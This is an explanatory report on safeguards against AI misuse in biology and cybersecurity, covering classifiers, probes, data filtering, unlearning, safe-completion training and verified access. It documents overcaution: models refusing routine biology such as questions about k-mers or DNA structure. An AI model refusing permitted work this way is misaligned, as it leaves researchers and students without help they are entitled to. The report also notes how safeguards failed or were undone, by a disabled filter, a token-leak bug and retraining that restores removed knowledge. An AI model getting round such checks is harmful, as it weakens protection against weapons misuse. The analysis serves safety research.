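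This arrangement also saves compute, since the classifier that needs more of it runs on only 2% of the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first step that used little compute quickly rejected the great majority of negative cases and left the ambiguous ones for steps that used more.

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two stages. According to the model's system card, the first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether a message concerns one of these topics. If it does, the conversation goes to a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety. That model determines which category of a written threat taxonomy the reply falls into, if any, and blocks the reply if the category is high-risk. A question about how yeast makes bread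 rise could set off the first stage, but the second should let the answer through.

The monitor also restricts some help that the model's own training allows. In biology, this includes dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, although vetted organizations can apply for wider access. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that run on the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue.

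Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the 2025 design could miss harmful exchanges in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful alone. They replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with a single classifier that reads both and judges the answer in the context of the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a first stage that needed less.

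They settled on a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the main model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The main model has to compute that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model would need about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

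| Anthropic's design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100%) | Serious weaknesses found per million test prompts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

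The saving in computation is clear, but the weakness counts (13, two, five and one) are so small that they are only a rough guide to which design is safest. Cunningham and colleagues measured the last refusal rate in a shadow deployment, where the final system scored a month of real traffic without interfering with the conversations. If the classifier in the hypothetical example had a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and still caught 99 dangerous questions, about one flag in six would be correct.

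Probes also weaken one argument for trained refusals, which is that the main model has processed the whole conversation and a small classifier may not interpret it correctly. A probe takes the main model's internal activity as input, so it can use what that model has already computed. But probes lose some of the independence that makes classifiers attractive, because activity patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activity-based classifiers separately for each model. In Anthropic's tests, the probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

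### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. When the classifier blocked a question, the system offered an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or switched to it. Three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew Fable for a few weeks because of US export controls, not because of the classifier's false alarms.

People who tested the model quickly encountered the classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable refused about 35% of tasks, and the system sometimes switched models partway through.

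The classifier also flagged work that was only loosely biological. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to help rewrite a program called salmon in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The task was software engineering, but salmon analyzes RNA data, which may have triggered the classifier.

Elementary questions also went to the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology in class among the uses that the original classifier often blocked. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the blocking became a running joke, and quotes an observer saying that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

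Anthropic had expected the complaints. Its tests showed that Fable could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. The company also argued that harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

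Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Starting with a very broad one let Anthropic offer Fable to people in other fields while it refined the boundary. It judged that frustrating biologists for a while was better than risking a catastrophe. This is the same trade-off as in the base-rate example, with each miss treated as very harmful.

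Anthropic released the revised classifier on August 7. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail and had asked internal and external experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful questions and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

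Fable still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin around the restricted topics, so the classifier flags some questions that are very likely harmless.

These events are good evidence that a company can move a classifier's boundary quickly. The revision came less than two months after the release, and the changes Anthropic describes were to the classifier, not to Fable itself. The 85% figure is weaker evidence about safety, because it measures fallbacks, not how many dangerous questions get through. The improvement also mostly helped people with everyday questions, while professional researchers, who might gain most from a stronger model, still had to wait.

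The launch classifier's false alarms came mainly from a rule that covered far more than dangerous biology, not from failures to recognize the topic. Anthropic wanted the classifier to flag nearly all biology, and by Vals AI's count it did. Even a classifier that recognized biology perfectly would have frustrated the same people, so Anthropic had to write a narrower rule and then train a classifier that could apply it.

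### Where nobody has switched it on

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws on Anthropic's Risk Report to describe a large gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

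A software setting intended only for internal use caused the gap by turning off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers received no records of flagged exchanges, so the gap was hard to notice. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that someone planning harm could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

Anthropic later ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises to test the safeguards. That is reassuring about what happened, as far as one model's judgment can be, but the gap is no less serious, because nothing in the system would have stopped a real attempt.

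Supporters of classifiers can fairly reply that this was a failure of management. The classifiers never saw the exchanges, and a company can prevent a repeat by logging every exemption and regularly checking that the safeguards are running. Supporters can also point out that a separate detector is useful even after such a failure, since Anthropic searched old transcripts with a newer model. But the software around a classifier is part of the safeguard, and it can fail too. During the prototype's trial, Sharma and colleagues found an error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A refusal trained into the model does not depend on that software, which is a good reason to use both refusal training and a classifier.

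The case for classifiers is strongest for models that companies run on their own servers, because people who download a model can leave out its classifier, however well it is managed, and can omit a probe just as easily. A developer can still publish a classifier with the weights, or recommend one such as HaloGuard, and a hospital or school that wants to offer the model safely can install it and adjust it to its own rules.

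## The case for removing the knowledge

Trained refusals and topic classifiers both leave the information in the model and are meant to keep it out of the responses. The alternative is to train a model that never learns the information. If the training data contains nothing about rivers, the model has no facts about the Nile to reveal, however someone words the question and even if the surrounding software fails.

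Removing the knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People can run such a model without the classifier or train it further until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. In a statement published by the University of Oxford, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, said a model that had never seen the unwanted material "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

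Developers can pursue this by data filtering, before they train the model, or by unlearning, once it is finished.

### From keyword screen to finished model

Casper was describing an experiment on biology relevant to weapons, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers needed a safe stand-in for the dangerous material, so they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions released in 2024. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but fairly harmless. One question is about which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

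The first step was a keyword screen. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, and a program then searched every training document for them. For rivers, the list might include "tributary", "estuary" and "Danube". Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data without further checks. This screen cleared about 92% of the documents and took very little computation.

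A screen like this also flags documents that aren't about the subject, such as a crime novel set on the Danube, so a classifier then checks whether each flagged document is relevant. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labeled documents. It processed only the flagged documents, so it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

The developer then removes the documents that score above a threshold, replaces them with the same amount of other text, and trains a model from scratch. Finally, the developer compares this model with one trained on the unfiltered data, testing both on the removed subject, related subjects (here, ordinary high-school and college biology) and unrelated abilities.

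O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the screen flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

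A model can beat chance on WMDP without knowing the material. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options together and they measure the probability it assigns to each one. In that format, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

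### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers next trained the filtered models on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models' scores could rise, but they stayed well below the unfiltered model's even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a company might do for innocent reasons, did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that diverts a model's internal activity.

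The team acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and the training took about 17 hours on two processors. They expected suitable text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

That obstacle depends on the subject. Protein language models learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot learns to predict words, and their developers often release the weights. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and largely spared the rest, and the effect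 grew with model size. But training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 in computing, even for the largest models, so anyone who has the sequences can undo the filtering. This matters in practice because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

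*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models can use the missing knowledge, without further training, when the prompt supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed these questions even with the abstract. No combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text used together.

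### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. If the topic to remove were the course of the Nile, a filter might discard a 300-page history of Egypt because of one paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaces them.

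With the stricter version, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering grew more effective as the models got larger, and the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

A model that lacks knowledge of a topic won't necessarily refuse questions about it, though. One filtered model, when asked about dry lips, replied that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Similarly, a model that has never read about the Nile may make up its length, so the developer still has to train the model to decline.

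Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. Some earlier work had suggested that filtering would make this harder, since a model might need to know a subject to recognize it. They trained models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal lets a model separate what it was trained on from what it was not. If so, the model can recognize medicine in general but has trouble with distinctions within it. Their filtered models were indeed worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so filtering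 would be little help to a developer who wanted different rules for the two.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Filtering can't remove knowledge from an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch. Unlearning tries to reach the same result with a short additional round of training. Three objectives are common, and they change different things.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss. If the model gives an unwanted text y the probability p(y), the developer minimizes:

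L = log p(y)

Each step makes sentences about the Nile less probable. This loss has no lowest value. It is about −4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and −9.2 when it is 0.0001, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability after the model has stopped producing the text, which can damage the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimization limits the push. It resembles direct preference optimization, but it has only dispreferred text and no preferred reply:

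L = −(2/β)·log σ(−β·Δ(y))

The symbols have the same meanings as in direct preference optimization, so Δ falls as the unwanted text becomes less probable. The loss then approaches zero and the push weakens. With β = 1, once a passage is 100 times less probable than it was at the start, the push on its log-probability is about 2% of its initial strength. Developers often add a second term to preserve the model's behavior on text it should keep.

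Both of these objectives work on the probabilities of the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which its inventors published together with WMDP, works on internal activity:

L = ‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

Here h is the activity at one chosen layer, x_f is text to forget and x_r is text to retain. The vector u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c sets its length. The first term drives the activity on every passage about rivers towards the same meaningless vector, so that later layers receive nothing useful. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activity on other text close to that of the original model. Circuit breaking has a similar structure, but it only turns the activity away from its old direction, without setting a specific new one as RMU does.

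None of the three objectives directly requires the stored facts to disappear. Lowering a sentence's probability or scrambling one layer can stop the model from using a fact that remains elsewhere in the weights. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, cite several analyses which found that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without deleting it. Rathi and Radford's comparison is consistent with this. In their largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The advantage of filtering therefore depends heavily on how thorough it is.

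### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed knowledge from a model near the frontier. Refusals had not been very effective in the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in tests by US and UK government institutes, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write software exploits.

Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose steadily with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in a late stage of general training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

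The company then measured the effect on an in-house test of turning recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3.

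One likely reason is that hacking is largely programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely, and to exploit it, the model has to reason about what the program will do. Moonshot kept both skills on purpose because its customers want them. Removing the security material may therefore take away familiar examples while leaving the model able to work out a method. Some biology is different because it depends on observation. For example, a model can't deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Filtering should therefore work better on specific findings than on skills a model can rebuild from general ability.

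The result fits that explanation, but there is another. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot may also have failed to remove some of the security material. The comparison is good evidence that removing a subject late in training does little to a skill like this one, but weaker evidence about filtering the subject out from the start.

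Moonshot's aim was also modest. The company wanted to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, not to produce a model that couldn't hack. By its own count, the released model solved fewer tasks than a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%.

Other laboratories' accounts from 2026 provide less evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, is interested in whether curating pretraining data can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialized knowledge. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls this an active research question, not an established solution.

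### Lost neighbors and costly mistakes

A filter for dangerous biology may also remove biology that students and doctors need. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they filtered too aggressively, the model's performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, no harmless ability fell significantly, but the safety gain was also small. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the model's margin over guessing by a third.

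Supporters reply that a more precise filter removes less useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did, though it still fell slightly. But most of these studies rely on standard benchmarks, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that such tests don't detect. For example, a working biologist might notice gaps that don't show up on a multiple-choice exam.

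Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are also slow to correct. Anthropic narrowed the overly broad biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 in less than two months without changing the model. If it had used the same rule to filter the pretraining data, it would have needed to retrain the model from scratch or train it further on the missing material.

A filter's quality is hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents and found that a large model following written instructions was the most accurate. But when they used it as a second check on documents that their chosen classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering, possibly because the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Rathi and Radford mislabeled some tokens at random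 and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

They suggest compensating with a stricter threshold. This removes more harmless text along with the harmful, but a large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse overall. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different remedy, which reserves part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject during pretraining and sets those weights to zero afterwards. The method tolerated labeling errors in a small experiment that used stories in two languages and aimed to remove one of them.

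### Experts who need the knowledge

A vaccine researcher has good reasons to ask about viruses, but a filtered model lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including trusted ones. The usual solution is to keep two models. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered version for the public and a full version for vetted users, and they found that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a restricted database. The filtered model's ability to use supplied text is an advantage in this case.

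*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in a single model. Training ties hazardous answers to a special token, and the model refuses without it. The company's software adds the token for permitted uses, and users can't add it themselves. This solves the access problem for a model on the company's own servers, but it gives up the main advantage of removal, because anyone who obtains the weights also obtains the knowledge.

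Under all of these arrangements, someone must decide who counts as an expert and what to leave out of the public version. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety methods, points out that the same filters can suppress historical events or political views. It adds that manipulating public data can affect even models whose developers never chose to filter anything. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is off limits, but they may mistake a gap in the training data for ordinary ignorance.

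### When the model can look it up

The objection that has gained the most force since 2025 is that many models can now search the web. If a filtered model can use an abstract placed in its prompt, it can also use one it finds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues responded that a person with access to a search tool could use it directly, so the model would add little.

O'Brien (2026), in a post on the forum LessWrong, no longer finds this answer convincing because it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien can program, for instance, but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments day and night. O'Brien is somewhat worried that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and predicts that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. A reader of O'Brien's earlier summary had raised the related problem that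 a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science without looking anything up.

Rathi and Radford accept that large models might learn a removed subject from a few examples or a search, but they think removing it still helps because the model would have to reason about the subject at length, giving a classifier much more text to judge than a fluent answer would. This benefits a company that runs the model on its own servers and can read the reasoning. For models that people download, O'Brien argues that developers need a way to keep the model from reasoning about dangerous material even when someone supplies it, and that finding one will take new science, not just more filtering.

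## The case against deciding by topic

Refusal training, topic classifiers and data filtering all start from a list of subjects, and critics think this is a mistake. Suppose a developer banned the topic of rivers because it feared that someone would sabotage a dam. The ban would block a question about the length of the Nile, which wouldn't help a saboteur. It would also block "Why do dams fail?", which engineering students and dam inspectors ask far more often than attackers do. The developer wants to withhold something much narrower, such as the weak points of a particular dam in enough detail to act on.

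Critics would rather base refusals on how much detail the user requests, how much harm the answer could do, or who is asking. Detail and potential harm usually increase together, since an overview of a dangerous subject rarely helps anyone cause harm.

### Scoring the answer

OpenAI built a training method on this idea and used it for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem using two requests about setting off a firework charge from a distance. Both asked for the same electrical figures, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which the company had trained to refuse, answered the first in full, with a list of components, and refused the second in one line. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request sounded innocent.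 It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

The method, safe-completion training, builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written policy. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, scoring models give each reply two marks between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

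r = h × s

Here s is safety, which is 1 for a reply that fully follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a minor one. Helpfulness, h, can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a useful alternative and a clear explanation. With invented scores, four replies to a request for a named dam's weak points might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
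|---|---|---|---|
| The weak points, in detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| How engineers inspect dams, with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| How engineers inspect dams | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a reply with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also scores low, so training favors the most useful reply that stays within the policy.

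OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit activity. The old version required the model to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new criterion is "meaningful facilitation", which means that a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves commonly work, but may not give targeted or highly actionable help.

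Topic and intent still matter under this scheme. Every safety-related training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit activity, and the category determines which rules the scoring model applies. A user who says they plan to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information they request would otherwise be allowed.

### How it compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other version on harmless and malicious ones. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Those two models differ in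 many other ways, so the new training probably accounts for only part of the gap.

A reasoning model did this grading, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with it. On 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, they rated 90% of replies from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply more helpful 30% of the time.

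The remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters for dual-use subjects because a model will sometimes misclassify a request, and the damage then depends on how much information its answer reveals.

On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version gained more than a point in helpfulness on a four-point scale, but this result is less impressive than it looks. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a reply that adds safety advice the next one up, so a model can gain a point just by declining more informatively. A developer can get that benefit without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal boundary and steers the model towards explanations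 and constructive alternatives.

OpenAI now uses both the topic and the content of the answer. It trains GPT-6 Astra to give the harmless part of an answer, and its two-stage monitor uses a topic flag only to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

### Deciding by who is asking

A vaccine developer may need the detail that a safe completion leaves out. No scoring method solves this, because the same laboratory protocol that helps the developer could also help someone cause harm. Companies have therefore begun to set different limits for verified users.

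Anthropic does this by selling the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the program's safeguards as "more permissive for biology-related work", so verified users still face some limits. Anthropic also keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which gives these users less privacy.

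How much a scientist gains from verification depends on their work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Verification might change very little for someone who mostly analyzes data, but it would matter much more to someone who studies viruses or toxins, or designs molecules. Anthropic said in August that Fable still handed requests in those areas to a weaker model.

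In 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. But in late August 2026, it was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on a program for access to the stronger Mythos-class models.

Security specialists have a separate route, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It has three levels of access, one of which is open to people on Pro and Max plans. Everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws does not require verification.

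OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form requires organizations to prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching. The terms cover controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access, and require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most customers must also pay OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that broke the terms. Approved organizations get access to OpenAI's mainline models, but its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application.

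### Three tiers for biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has proposed a policy that combines identity checks with much narrower topics. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological questions into three sets and recommends a rule for each.

| Set | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens; how to get past the screening of DNA orders | No general user; only specially vetted biosecurity testers |
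| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Detailed methods for engineering viruses or measuring quantities of a pathogen | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | Ordinary laboratory techniques; general or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The first set is meant to be tiny compared with all of biology, and Marshall and colleagues would also remove it from models' training data. An additional label marks questions about especially dangerous pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. A company could use this label to let a verified laboratory ask about virus engineering in general while withholding answers about those agents.

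This policy is still based on topic, but it divides "biology" into many smaller topics and often also depends on the level of detail, so that anyone can get an overview of a dangerous subject while access to a working protocol is restricted. That answers much of the critics' complaint, provided that someone can determine where the boundaries should be. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions that illustrate the three sets, and a question was included only if expert reviewers agreed on it. Marshall and colleagues still describe the threshold of risk as a gradient and accept that experts may disagree about cases near it.

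### Complaints from working scientists

Many of the questions that scientists complain about would probably belong in SecureBio's open tier. The fallbacks at Fable 5's launch drew a backlash, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, and scientists have complained about other models too. Constantinides and Quick (2026) describe in *Asking open models about molecular biology* a week in which Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about what a k-mer is (a stretch of sequence k letters long), yet freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

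In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick compared several models on a routine laboratory question. When doctors look for microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing its DNA, human DNA can swamp the microbial DNA. One remedy is to add saponin, a soap-like plant compound that breaks open human cells, and an enzyme that destroys the DNA they release. Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked the models to research how this works and why it works best in salty conditions.

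Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded their answers between 60% and 85%. The two best came from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight. DeepSeek's top-scoring answer cost five cents, compared with two cents for the refusal.

One question, written and graded by one expert, isn't enough to show how often Opus 5.5 refuses routine work. Constantinides and Quick also report that Claude's sensitivity varies even within one release, so Opus 5.5 might answer the same question on another day. The comparison is stronger evidence that refusing this question protected nobody, since anyone could get a good answer from a model with downloadable weights.

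SecureBio's tests provide broader evidence that some models decide by subject more than others. Marshall and colleagues put their questions to 52 models and looked for patterns in what each refused. The models differed mostly in how often they refused, but about a tenth of the variation followed the difference between practical and conceptual questions. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Critics would expect this from safeguards that respond to the subject, but it could also reflect a deliberate choice to be cautious near dangerous topics.

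### What defenders of topic rules reply

Defenders of topic rules point out that people can lie about their intentions, and that real credentials don't prove good intentions. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and such a program could presumably employ qualified scientists at respectable institutions. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 where scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Confirming that they were scientists would not have shown whether their intentions were good. Marshall and colleagues, who favor verified access, also note that coworkers may share a login, impostors may pass the checks, and institutions vary in how well they supervise research.

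This objection is weaker against a system that judges the answer. In OpenAI's firework example, the innocent wording worked on o3 because its response depended on the user's apparent intent. If a model withholds the figures from everyone, lying about intent doesn't help a user get them.

But judging each answer separately, as safe-completion training does, can miss replies that are too general to matter alone but could together help an attacker. A broad topic rule would block them all. A company can reduce the risk by monitoring whole conversations, but it can't see what the same person asks a rival's model. Marshall and colleagues found that using Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside GPT-5.5 produced answers to 9.3% more restricted questions than using GPT-5.5 alone. Their test counted answers to separate questions, so it doesn't show that anyone could combine them into a workable plan.

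Identity checks also exclude some honest users. OpenAI's biology program accepts organizations, so an independent researcher or a student whose university has not applied has no obvious way to join. A small laboratory might meet the scientific requirements but lack the staff to monitor insiders, or be unwilling to accept the legal liability. These users have to rely on the public version, which is less of a problem if it handles ordinary biology well.

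The last reply is that a broad rule is easier to apply consistently. It is usually simpler to decide whether a question is about virology than whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that even intent is partly subjective, and that their automatic grader labeled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. A broad rule is also quicker to deploy, as Fable's launch showed.

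Simple rules don't guarantee consistent behavior, though. A safeguard that blocks a question about k-mers but allows a discussion of dangerous viruses in the same week isn't applying any sensible rule about biology, broad or narrow. A broad topic rule has an advantage only if the model or classifier has learned the topic its developer had in mind.

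## Whether a trained refusal covers the whole topic and stops at its edge

A developer who bans the topic of rivers wants the model to decline questions about the Nile, even if no training example mentioned it, and to keep answering questions about oceans. Success is hard to measure on a dangerous subject, because developers have already trained most chatbots to refuse such questions. If a model declines 95% of questions about explosives after a new round of training, it might have declined many of them before.

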